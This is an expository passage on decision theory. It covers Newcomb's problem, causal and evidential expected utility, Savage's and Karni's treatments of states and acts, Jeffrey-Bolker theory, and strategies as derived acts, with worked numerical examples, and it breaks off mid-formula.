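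We can use the contents of the opaque box as the states:

| Act | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking two boxes is better by $1,000 in each state, so it dominates. But we can also use the accuracy of the prediction:

| Act | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

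Now neither act dominates. With a probability of 0.99 that the prediction is right,

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
EU(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

and you should take one box.

In both tables, exactly one of the two states holds, and every row assigns exactly one consequence to each state. Both acts are therefore functions from states to consequences in either table, so the definition of a function gives us no reason to prefer either table.

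Act-independence does give a reason, but the reason depends on which kind of independence we require. The contents of the box are causally independent of your choice, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. They are not evidentially independent of it, because the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take two. The accuracy of the prediction is evidentially independent of your choice, because the probability that the prediction is right is 0.99 given either choice. But it is not causally independent, because if the box is full, you make the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking two.

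A causal decision theorist evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and an evidential decision theorist by what one should expect given that one chooses it. Skyrms compares the two methods using states K₁, …, Kₙ that the agent cannot influence. If V(A, K) is the value of choosing A when K obtains, the value of A is

causal: P(K₁)·V(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ)·V(A, Kₙ)
evidential: P(K₁ | A)·V(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ | A)·V(A, Kₙ)

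where P(K | A) is the probability of K given A. Skyrms attributes the causal formula to Savage, provided that the states are suitably chosen, and the evidential one to Richard Jeffrey.

Let p be the causal theorist's probability that the box is full. In the table whose states are the box's contents, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p to her and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. In the same table, the evidential theorist gives "full" a probability of 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes two. She gets $990,000 and $11,000 again, and takes one. The causal theorist can also use the table whose states are whether the prediction is right, but she must give "prediction right" a probability of p if she takes one box and 1 − p if she takes two. Two boxes are again worth $1,000 more. Each theorist therefore reaches the same answer from either table, and the two disagree about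 which probabilities to use.

The evidential theorist can point out that people who take one box leave with far more money on average. The causal theorist replies that the predictor had put more money in front of those people, and that each would have left with another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright favour taking both boxes for anyone who knows that her choice doesn't affect the contents. They add that they would take both if the opaque box became transparent. This doesn't settle much, because an evidential theorist would do the same. Once you can see the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them.

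Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing that the 99% figure could instead mean that 99% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so. Suppose, to invent an example, that the predictor expects only 100 people out of 10,000 to take one box, and that 99% of each group choose as expected. Then 99 of those 100 take one box and find the million, but 99 of the other 9,900 also take one box and find nothing. So a person who takes one box has only an even chance of the million. The evidential theorist would still take one box, since its expected payoff is about $500,000 and that of taking both is about $1,100, but she could no longer use a single probability for "prediction right" in both rows.

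Knowing how you will decide can restrict the probabilities further. Skyrms considers a predictor who is certain to be right and an agent who knows that she will maximise causal expected utility. She can work out that she will take both boxes, so she must already be certain that the opaque box is empty. *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (Gaifman 1999) proposes a principle of "acyclicity" to block paradoxical reasoning in which agents refer to their own choices.

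### Building states from acts

For the smoker, Schmidtz and Wright suggest changing the states to whether smoking causes cancer. To keep the table small, suppose that if it does, every smoker gets cancer, and that nobody gets cancer any other way.

| Act | Smoking is harmless | Smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 101 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | 100 | 100 |

These states are causally independent of the choice, because smoking or abstaining doesn't change whether smoking causes cancer. Smoking no longer dominates, and with these utilities she should abstain if the probability that smoking causes cancer is above 1/100.

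Each column in this table describes what would happen if she smoked and what would happen if she didn't. Savage starts with states and defines acts as functions from states to consequences. We can generalise the table by reversing this order, starting with acts and consequences and defining states as functions from acts to consequences. Karni finds this approach in Fishburn's 1970 work and in later papers by economists. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, takes it from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who attributed it to Jeffrey.

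To avoid using "act" in two senses, this section uses Karni's term "basic actions" for the things an agent can actually do. Let A be the set of basic actions and C the set of consequences. A state is then a function s: A → C, so m basic actions and n consequences give nᵐ states. Each state specifies what every basic action would lead to, so performing an action does not change which state obtains.

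The philosopher David Lewis used something similar in his version of causal decision theory. He defined a *dependency hypothesis* as a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Her probabilities for these hypotheses replace probabilities for states. A dependency hypothesis may give only the chances of various consequences for each option, whereas a state in the reverse construction specifies a single consequence for each.

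In Newcomb's problem there are two basic actions and four possible sums of money, which gives 4² = 16 states. But one box can only contain $1,000,000 or nothing, and two boxes can only contain $1,001,000 or $1,000. Karni would give zero probability to any state that breaks such a constraint, provided everyone agrees on it. Four states remain:

| Basic action | Full either way | Empty either way | Prediction right either way | Prediction wrong either way |
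|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table combines the two earlier ones. In the two columns on the right, the box's contents would vary with your choice. If you are sure they can't, you give both columns zero probability, and taking two boxes is better by $1,000.

Suppose instead that you give probability q to "prediction right either way" and none to "prediction wrong either way". Taking one box gains you $999,000 if the prediction is right either way and loses you $1,000 in "full either way" and "empty either way", so it is better if q is above 1/1,000. This fits Schmidtz and Wright's view that someone who can't rule out an influence on the prediction has reason to take one box. The evidential theorist can still object that taking one box is evidence for "full either way" over "empty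 either way". Building states from acts guarantees that they are causally independent of the choice, but not that they are evidentially independent of it.

The construction also adds states to Savage's omelette example. Breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible consequences, as does breaking it into the saucer. Throwing it away has one, because Karni doesn't count the unseen waste of a good egg as a separate consequence. This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states. In two of them, the same egg would turn out good if broken into one container and rotten if broken into the other. Savage excludes these two states by assuming that inspection is infallible, whereas Karni lets the cook decide whether they have zero probability.

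Nobody can observe such a state in full. In Karni's example, a patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins can't find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. He learns only that the true state is one of those in which the operation at Johns Hopkins gives the result he got.

### Acts that contradict their states

If states are functions from basic actions to consequences, some of the acts that Savage's theorem needs turn out to be contradictory. Schipper shows this with a person who can own a firm or not own it, where the consequence is either $100 or $0. Two basic actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states, and there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from those states to the two consequences. Here are five of the 16:

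| Function | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Whichever is better | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Whichever is worse | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 in every state | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Only the top two rows are basic actions. Schipper calls a function *coherent* if, in every state, it gives a consequence that some basic action would have in that state. The third and fourth rows are coherent, since they only combine the basic actions. The last row is not coherent because it gives $100 in s₄, which is by definition the state in which the person gets nothing whether or not they own the firm.

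A coherent function must give $100 in s₁ and $0 in s₄, but it can give either sum in each of s₂ and s₃. So four functions are coherent and 12 are incoherent. Both constant acts are incoherent, because $0 in every state contradicts s₁ and $100 in every state contradicts s₄. Constant acts are also incoherent in larger examples with at least two consequences, because for any consequence there is a state in which no basic action leads to it.

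Schipper concludes that enlarging the set of actions does not remove the problem. If someone could hand the person $100 in s₄, accepting the money would be another basic action, and the states would have to specify its consequence too. The old s₄ would split into a state where accepting yields $100 and one where it yields nothing, and the constant act that gives $100 in every state would be incoherent in the second. His argument assumes that any action might have any consequence. If everyone agrees that accepting the money can only yield $100, Karni's constraint gives zero probability to the state in which it yields nothing. The constant act is then coherent in all the remaining states, but only because we have ruled out some others in advance.

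The number of incoherent functions also grows quickly. Three basic actions and two consequences give eight states and 256 functions. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) note that if the states allow for every possible causal relationship, a person cannot compare the vast majority of pairs of acts. They infer that giving up completeness, which is part of P1, may be less of a loss than economists often assume.

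Schipper considers three ways to deal with incoherent acts, and thinks each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. One is to keep only the states in which every consequence results from some basic action. For the firm, these are s₂ and s₃, and all four functions on them are coherent. But the person's behaviour doesn't show that s₁ and s₄ have zero probability. This method also fails completely when there are more consequences than basic actions. Savage's cook has three basic actions and six consequences, so no state includes all six and none would be kept.

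Leaving out states can also make a person seem to violate the axioms. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. Many people prefer A to B but D to C. This violates P2, since C and D are just A and B with $100 added on blue. Schipper adds a state in which A and D pay but B and C do not, which we can picture as drawing a brown ball the experimenter didn't mention. With 30 balls of each announced colour and one brown ball, the four bets have expected values of about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so both preferences are now consistent with maximizing expected utility. The example shows that a violation of P2 is always relative to a set of states. It is weaker as an explanation of the experiment, because one brown ball accounts only for preferences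 worth about a dollar.

Another option is to keep all the states and allow only coherent acts. If we cut two coherent acts along an event and join the pieces, the result is also coherent, so P2 still makes sense. But no coherent act is constant, and even Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem needs two constant acts. All coherent acts also agree in s₁ and in s₄, so we can't learn from a person's choices how likely they think these states are. This doesn't affect the choices of someone who maximises expected utility, because a consequence shared by all the acts cancels out.

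Under other decision rules, dropping a state where the acts agree can change the choice. Suppose an agent considers several probability distributions and picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest. In an example of Schipper's, act a yields $132, $0 and −$36 in three states, and act b yields $36, $60 and −$36. The agent considers the distributions (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The lowest expected values are $24 for a and $20 for b, so she chooses a. If we drop the third state, where the acts agree, and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1, the lowest values become $44 for a and $48 for b, so she chooses b.

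The remaining option is to accept incoherent acts. The economist Robert Aumann complained to Savage in a 1971 letter that one could construct nonsensical acts, such as getting sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Savage answered that he found this fanciful but not nonsense, and was prepared to live with such acts until something better came along. Schipper observes that people do sign contradictory contracts, some of which end up in court. But it is unclear how an experimenter could offer anyone a choice between two incoherent acts, or what we would learn from the choice.

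Aumann also described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, yet he would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because the money would be worthless to him without her. In this example, her death is both a state and a consequence. Savage replied that he could contemplate her dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. To fit such dangers into the theory, he was even willing to say that he would not mind being hanged if it did not damage his health or reputation.

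Karni's states make Savage's reply less strange. The basic actions are having the operation and avoiding it, and a state specifies whether the wife would live or die under each. An act under which she lives in every state is then an imaginary treatment that always works, which the husband can at least conceive of. But if she has this treatment instead of the operation, nobody finds out whether the operation would have succeeded, so nobody could settle a bet on it. Karni admits that the method then relies on asking the husband about hypothetical choices.

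### States and observed preferences

Even coherent acts may be impossible to offer. Using the bowl only if the egg is good requires knowing the state in advance, and so does doing "whichever is better". This is a problem for anyone who, like Savage, wants choices to reveal preferences.

In *States and Eventualities*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues argue that we should understand the states of axiomatic decision theory as "eventualities", which the theory implicitly assumes to be independent of how we observe preferences. They distinguish eventualities from states that resolve all uncertainty.

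Independence from the process of observation differs from act-independence. To discover a person's probabilities from her choices, an experimenter has to offer her many choices between two acts. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that this assumes the state does not change from one choice to the next. That is reasonable for the omelette, since offering the cook a bet does not change whether an egg is rotten.

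It is less reasonable to assume that the state stays the same whichever options are offered in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an experimenter offers you various bets to find out how likely you think it is that the box is full. If the predictor foresees which options you will face and how you will respond, it may fill the box for one set of options and leave it empty for another. Your choice never changes what is already in the box, so causal act-independence holds every time. But the contents still depend on which options the experimenter offers, so we can't combine your answers as if they were all about the same state.

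The published version, *States and Contingencies* (2020), uses *contingency* for something that may leave some uncertainty unresolved but lets us observe, at least in principle, preferences among functions from contingencies to outcomes. In simple problems, states and contingencies are the same. In harder ones, according to the paper, the analyst has to give up either observable preferences or states that resolve all uncertainty.

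The choice of states affects which actions we can treat as functions. If each state specifies the result of every basic action, then each action has exactly one consequence in each state, but many of the other functions that Savage's theorem needs are incoherent or impossible to offer. If the states are contingencies such as "the firm makes a profit this year", we can offer bets on them, but a basic action may not have a single consequence in each. For instance, the owner's income could also depend on how much of the profit the firm pays out.

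## Acts as propositions

Richard Jeffrey avoided these difficulties by not treating acts as functions. In his theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent's beliefs and desires are about *propositions*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I buy health insurance", and philosophers often identify it with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true if she chooses. We can call such a proposition an *option* to distinguish it from Savage's functions.

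States and consequences are propositions too, and whether a proposition is a state or a consequence depends on who is deciding. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances.

The propositions form a *Boolean algebra*, meaning that if p and q belong to the collection, so do "p and q", "p or q" and "not p". The agent assigns a probability to every proposition, and a value, which Jeffrey calls its *desirability*, to every proposition except the contradiction.

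### The desirability formula

An option can come true in different ways. Its value is the average value of those ways, weighted by how probable each is given the option. If exactly one of the states S₁, …, Sₙ obtains, the value of an option A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A)·V(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A)·V(A and Sₙ).

This is the evidential formula for Newcomb's problem, applied to propositions. The conditional probability P(S | A) is P(A and S) divided by P(A), so it can differ from one option to another. V(A and S) can itself be an average over more detailed possibilities rather than the value of a final consequence, and the theory doesn't require a most detailed level where the averaging stops.

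Bradley discusses someone who is deciding whether to buy health insurance. The values here are invented.

| Option | Good health | Poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | full income, less premiums: 90 | reduced income, plus a payout: 60 |
| Don't buy | full income: 100 | reduced income, no payout: 20 |

Insured people may take less care of their health, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. Suppose the probability of good health is 0.7 if she buys and 0.8 if she doesn't. Then

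V(buy) = 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81
V(don't buy) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

and she should not buy. If she thinks she is equally likely to buy or not, her overall probability of good health is 0.75. Using that figure in both rows would give 82.5 for buying and 80 for not buying, which is the wrong way round.

Savage's theory can also give the right answer, but it needs different states, such as "healthy either way" with probability 0.7, "healthy only if uninsured" with probability 0.1, and "unwell either way" with probability 0.2. The two options are then again worth 81 and 84. As Bradley says, finding suitable states in practice would mean identifying the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link a person's insurance to her health, which can be very difficult. Jeffrey's formula lets her use her original states.

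The same formula gives a value to any other proposition with positive probability. Take "I am in good health". The probability of being healthy and insured is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability of being healthy and uninsured is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The value of the proposition is therefore (0.35 × 90 + 0.40 × 100)/0.75, or about 95.3. In Savage's theory, the state of good health would have a probability but no utility.

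### Bolker's theorem

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem behind this theory. Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's result came before his own book and made it possible.

The theorem concerns a person's preferences among all the propositions in an algebra except the contradiction. The algebra must be complete, which roughly means that it allows infinitely long "and"s and "or"s. It must also be *atomless*, which means that every proposition in it can come true in at least two more specific ways. A coin toss would be enough to split any proposition like this. The person's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two less familiar axioms.

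*Averaging* applies to two propositions, p and q, that can't both be true. It requires the agent to rank "p or q" between p and q, or level with both if she is indifferent between them. If she would rather spend the afternoon at the beach than at the museum, then learning only that she will spend it at one or the other should be better news than the museum and worse news than the beach.

*Impartiality* lets us detect when two propositions are equally probable. Suppose p and q both have value 0, r has value 10 and probability 0.2, and no two of them can be true together. If p has probability 0.2, then "p or r" has value 5. If q has probability 0.3, then "q or r" has value only 4, because r accounts for a smaller share of its probability. A person is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" only if p and q are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every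 suitable r. It plays the same role as Savage's P4, but without bets or prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it less intuitive than Averaging and quotes Jeffrey's defence: "The axiom is there because we need it".

If all these conditions hold, then there are a probability and a desirability function such that she ranks propositions by their desirability.

### Savage and Jeffrey compared

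| | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | functions from states to consequences | propositions |
| Impossible combinations | she must rank them | they are not in the ranking |
| Probabilities for her own options | none | one for each option |
| What her preferences determine | one probability function, and utility up to zero and unit | usually many pairs of probability and desirability functions |

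In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theory requires an act that yields the consequence "I drink lemonade in hot weather" even when the weather is cold. In Jeffrey's theory, "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and the weather is cold" is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't have to rank it. Jeffrey also objected to functions that conflict with what the agent believes about causes. In Bradley's example, someone may think he can arrive on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, without thinking he can arrive late if it is light and on time if it is heavy.

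Jeffrey's theory has no counterpart of P2, which says that a preference between two acts should not depend on a consequence they share. Suppose that if you aren't injured, an office job is worth 50 to you and a roofing job 60. The risk of injury is 10% in the office job and 30% in the roofing job. If injured workers in both jobs get compensation worth 40, the office job is worth 49 and the roofing job 54. If compensation falls to 0 in both, they are worth 45 and 42. Only a shared consequence has changed, yet it is reasonable to switch to the office job.

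Savage would reply that injury is not a proper state here, because it depends on the choice. But he also wanted to infer a person's beliefs from her preferences. As the encyclopedia points out, we would already need to know some of her beliefs to choose states she considers independent of her options.

Savage has the advantage when it comes to uniqueness. Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and a value of −2, and dry weather a probability of 0.4 and a value of 3. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.4 and a value of −3, and dry weather a probability of 0.6 and a value of 2. If P and V are Ann's functions, we can get Ben's numbers from hers by setting

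P′(X) = P(X)·(1 + V(X)/6)
V′(X) = V(X)/(1 + V(X)/6)

for every proposition X. V′ rises whenever V does, so Ann and Ben rank all propositions the same way, including more detailed ones such as "it rains and I stay at home". This works as long as nothing has a value of −6 or below for Ann. Their preferences can't tell us which of them thinks rain is more likely than not. If Ann's values had no upper or lower limit, no change of this kind would be possible and the probabilities would be unique.

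The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they tend to distrust claims about beliefs that choices can't reveal. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory gets this right, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine a person's beliefs. To get a unique probability, one can add conditions on which propositions the person considers more probable, as Joyce proposes, or add conditional propositions ("if p, then q") to the algebra, as Bradley does. Savage's advantage is also smaller than it looks, since his uniqueness result assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state.

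### An agent inside her own world

A more philosophical case for Jeffrey and Bolker's theory starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world she reasons about. She can have beliefs about what she will do or what she will believe tomorrow, and a theory of her beliefs should allow for them. It should also follow her own view of what is possible, and not make her rank things she is certain can't happen. Their theory handles both requirements well, unlike Savage's.

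A defender of Savage could include some facts about the agent in the states, such as her habits or someone's prediction of her choice. But the states cannot include her present choice if they are to be independent of it.

Leaving out whatever has probability zero also causes problems. A dart thrown at a board must land somewhere, though each point may have probability zero. More seriously, if an agent is certain that she won't choose an option, Jeffrey's theory leaves the value of that option undefined, because calculating P(S | A) would require dividing by zero. For example, someone who is sure she won't jump off a bridge can't use the formula to explain why jumping would be bad.

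### Probabilities for one's own options

Isaac Levi thinks that an agent who is deciding what to do should not have probabilities for her options. He argues for this using bets in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007). Suppose, with invented numbers, that option a is worth 10 to you and option b is worth 8. Someone offers you a bet that costs 4 and pays 5 if you choose a. Choosing a is worth 11 with the bet and 10 without it, and choosing b is worth 4 with the bet and 8 without it. You should take the bet and choose a. The same is true at any price below 5, because you can make sure you win. So a fair price for the bet is 5, the full amount it pays. If fair prices measure probabilities, your probability of choosing a is 1.

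But then you are certain that you won't choose b, and b is no longer a real possibility. The only options left are the ones the theory recommends, so it has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that you have usable probabilities for your options while you deliberate. You can still predict your choices when you aren't deliberating about them. He concludes that Jeffrey's single algebra, where every proposition has a probability, is unacceptable as a logic of decision.

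Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that your willingness to take the bet *and* choose a doesn't show what you would pay for the bet on its own. He compares this to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. He accepts that betting can't measure these probabilities in the usual way, because the offer of a bet gives you a new reason to choose a. He takes this to be a problem with the method of measurement, and I think he is right that it doesn't show that the probabilities don't exist.

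Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem. You agree to a bet on a at a fixed stake and price, and the other bettor then decides whether you buy or sell it. If you have no idea which it will be, the agreement gives you no new reason to choose a or avoid it. If you are cautious and judge each offer by its lowest expected value, the agreement is acceptable only if the price divided by the stake equals your probability of choosing a. He admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other bettor will do.

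Wolfgang Spohn objects more simply that these probabilities play no part in choosing, since people choose the option they like best however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that they could still help someone decide how to spend her time, because an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose deserves little thought. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), also rejects the main arguments against these probabilities and suggests further uses for them. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the disagreement is about terminology. If a degree of belief is by definition a disposition to bet, Levi's conclusion follows, but a slightly broader definition avoids it.

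In the insurance example, if the probability of buying rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two options are still worth 81 and 84, because the formula uses only probabilities *given* each option. But the value of "I am in good health" falls from 95.3 to about 91.1, because good health is now more likely to come with premiums to pay. Someone who agrees with Levi can therefore keep the formula for comparing options, provided she treats the conditional probabilities as basic and doesn't calculate them from P(A). But she has to give up Bolker's theorem in its original form, since it requires a ranking of every proposition. Rabinowicz says that the theorem's conditions on preference would have to be much weaker to allow gaps in the ranking.

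Conditional probabilities can also determine the missing probabilities of acts. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem correctly predicts 99% of the people who make each choice, and 99% of its predictions of each choice are correct. If x is the probability that you take one box and y is the probability that the predictor expects you to, then x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y) and y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). The only solution is x = y = 0.5, so these figures imply that you take one box with probability 0.5.

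### Options, consequences and language

Treating options as propositions makes it harder to distinguish what someone does from what results. If you can turn on a lamp whenever you like, "the lamp is on" is a proposition you can make true, so it is both an option and a consequence of pressing the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, as if they were like any other facts about the world.

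Levi (1992), in *Feasibility*, thinks the difference from Savage is smaller than Jeffrey suggests. Savage could have spoken of act propositions, state propositions and consequence propositions without changing the substance of his theory. The important difference is in the agent's attitude to each, since she judges how probable states are and how good consequences are. On this view, the same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another. That answers the complaint about different kinds of objects, but Jeffrey's algebra still doesn't identify which propositions the agent controls, so someone has to specify them separately.

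Another complaint is that the theory takes its algebra of propositions as given. It doesn't specify a language for the propositions, or how an agent should revise her values when she acquires new concepts. A natural rule for simple learning is that, after learning E, she values X as she previously valued "X and E", but this only works if E was already in the algebra. Like Savage's states, sets of possible worlds also leave no room for uncertainty about the digits of π.

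### One framework, two rules

Jeffrey's theory is closely associated with evidential decision theory, but a framework for describing beliefs and desires is different from a rule for choosing. Bradley writes the value of an option more generally as

V(A) = P_A(S₁)·U(A, S₁) + … + P_A(Sₙ)·U(A, Sₙ),

where P_A(S) is the probability of S that is relevant to choosing A, and U(A, S) is the value of choosing A when S obtains. Jeffrey takes P_A(S) to be P(S | A). Causal decision theorists use the same propositions but disagree about this probability.

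The evidential and causal rules give different answers if we keep every number in the insurance example but change the explanation. Suppose insurance has no effect on anyone's health, and insured people are ill more often only because frail people are more likely to buy it. The buyer doesn't know whether she is frail. The probability of good health is still 0.7 given that she buys and 0.8 given that she doesn't, so under the evidential rule buying is still worth 81 and not buying 84, and she should not buy. The causal theorist uses 0.75 for both options because buying would not change her health, although the same calculation was a mistake when insurance made people careless. Buying is then worth 82.5 and not buying 80, so under the causal rule she should buy.

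Choosing Jeffrey's framework therefore doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Levi thinks both rules have problems in the cases where they disagree, because those cases rely on assigning probabilities to the agent's own options.

### "I turn right"

Suppose a driver at a junction considers the proposition "I turn right". Jeffrey's formula can give it a value as long as it has a positive probability. Savage's proof requires much more, including that acts be functions from states to consequences. Even if the driver knows which roads are open, turning right may lead to different places depending on what she does at the next junction. Jeffrey's formula can average over those possibilities, but a function must assign a single consequence to each state.

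We could make the states detailed enough to fix where a right turn leads. "I turn right" would then determine a function, but the proof also has to cut functions along an event and join the pieces, and joining propositions with "or" does something different. Take the insurance example again, but now suppose that health is completely independent of insurance, with a 0.75 probability of good health. Savage's theory includes an act that leaves her uninsured if she is well and insured if she is ill. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. The corresponding proposition is "I am well and uninsured, or ill and insured". If her probability of buying is 0.9, the first part has a probability of 0.075 and the second 0.225, so the proposition is worth

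(0.075 × 100 + 0.225 × 60)/0.3 = 70.

Its value depends on how likely she is to buy, whereas the value of Savage's act does not.

Constant acts have no direct counterpart either. "I get a six-egg omelette" is a proposition, but it is true only in worlds where the cook gets one. Supposing it true makes it more likely that the egg was good, whereas the constant act would give the cook an omelette even if the egg were rotten.

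An event description such as "I turn right" leaves open what happens in each state, so it isn't enough for Savage's proof. Bradley shows that we can recover Savage's acts by adding conditionals to Jeffrey's algebra that do specify this, such as "if the bridge is open, I get home, and if it is closed, I don't". Given particular assumptions about the objects of choice, Savage's theory is then a special case of the extended theory.

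## Strategies as acts

"I turn right" leaves the rest of the journey open. Savage's omelette table has a similar gap. After breaking the egg into a saucer, the cook must still look at it, then add it to the others if it is good or discard it if it is rotten. If she discarded a good egg, the state would be the same, but she would get a five-egg omelette instead of a six-egg one. The saucer row lists one consequence for each state only because we assume the rest of her plan.

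A *strategy*, or policy, is a complete plan that fixes a move for every situation the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent makes one observation and then one move. Let o(s) be what she observes in state s, let π(x) be the move that her strategy π prescribes after observation x, and let c(s, m) be the consequence of making move m in state s. The strategy then gives the function

f(s) = c(s, π(o(s))).

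To find f(s), we look up what she observes in state s, the move π assigns to that observation, and the consequence of that move in s. Each step has exactly one result, so f assigns one consequence to each state and is an act in Savage's sense. Savage constructs acts this way in his chapter on observation, where he calls π a "strategy function" and f a "derived act".

### An umbrella and a forecast

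Suppose a commuter thinks rain has a probability of 0.4. Before deciding whether to take her umbrella, she will hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, both when it rains and when it doesn't. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has utility 8, and staying dry without one has utility 10.

A state has to specify both the weather and the forecast, so there are four states. With two moves and two possible forecasts, there are also 2² = 4 strategies. This table has a row for each state and a column for each strategy.

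| State | Probability | Follow the forecast | Always take it | Never take it | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, and rain forecast | 0.32 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain, but dry forecast | 0.08 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Dry, but rain forecast | 0.12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Dry, and dry forecast | 0.48 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| **Expected utility** | | **8.32** | **8** | **6** | **5.68** |

She should follow the forecast. Without it, the best she could do is 8, by always taking the umbrella, so hearing it is worth 0.32 to her.

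Now suppose she has to look up the forecast, and that the trouble of doing so lowers her utility by 0.1. "Look up the forecast" is a move, but it is not a function from states to consequences. If rain is coming and the forecast is for rain, she could look it up and end up either dry or wet, depending on what she does next. "Look it up and follow it" has one consequence in each state, and is worth 8.22. The same method works for any number of moves, as long as each state specifies what she would observe after each sequence of moves she could make.

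She now has four situations in which to choose: before looking, after deciding not to look, after a forecast of rain, and after a dry forecast. With two moves in each, she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, because a strategy fixes a move even in situations that it prevents from arising. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define strategies the same way in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. But if she doesn't look, it makes no difference what she would have done after each forecast. The 16 strategies give only six different functions, two if she doesn't look and four if she does, so she has six acts under Savage's rule for identifying acts.

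The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. In Savage's example, a shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality, and may first taste a few. The tasting has five possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 derived acts. With Savage's numbers, the best is to buy nothing after the worst result, one pound after either of the next two, two pounds after the fourth and three after the best. It is worth about 1.26, compared with 1 for the best purchase without tasting.

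Savage points out that a free observation can never lower the value of a decision problem, because the person can ignore it. He considers a patient who would rather not know whether his illness is fatal. Savage suggests that the information is not free, since it would make the rest of the patient's life miserable, though he grants that this interpretation may seem forced. In the formula, the distress belongs in c(s, m), so the patient's options are no longer just his earlier options with an observation added.

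### Strategies and cut-and-paste

The proof of Savage's theorem requires that we can combine any two acts on any event, using one act if the event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Strategies allow this for some events. Combining "always take it" and "never take it" according to the forecast gives "follow the forecast", which the commuter can carry out. Combining them according to the weather gives "take it if and only if it will rain". That function is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2, more than any of her strategies, but she can't carry it out because she can't observe tomorrow's weather. In general, combining two strategies that respond to the same observation gives another strategy if the observation reveals whether the event occurs.

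Strategies therefore supply some of the functions that seemed unrealistic when we considered only moves. A cook who can't see inside an egg can't make sure to use the bowl only for good eggs, but may come close by first holding each egg up to a bright light. Strategies don't supply every function the theorem needs, since no strategy keeps the commuter dry while walking in the rain without an umbrella.

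### Planning ahead and choosing on the spot

The commuter could choose a strategy the night before, or wait for the forecast and then decide. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather. If she waits and hears a dry forecast, her probability of rain becomes 0.08/0.56 = 1/7, and leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × 6/7, or about 8.57. If she hears a forecast of rain, the probability becomes 0.32/0.44 = 8/11, and leaving it is worth only about 2.73. So she leaves the umbrella after a dry forecast and takes it after a forecast of rain, just as she would under the best strategy chosen the night before.

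This isn't a coincidence. For any strategy π,

EU(π) = P(x₁)·EU(π(x₁) | x₁) + … + P(xₙ)·EU(π(xₙ) | xₙ),

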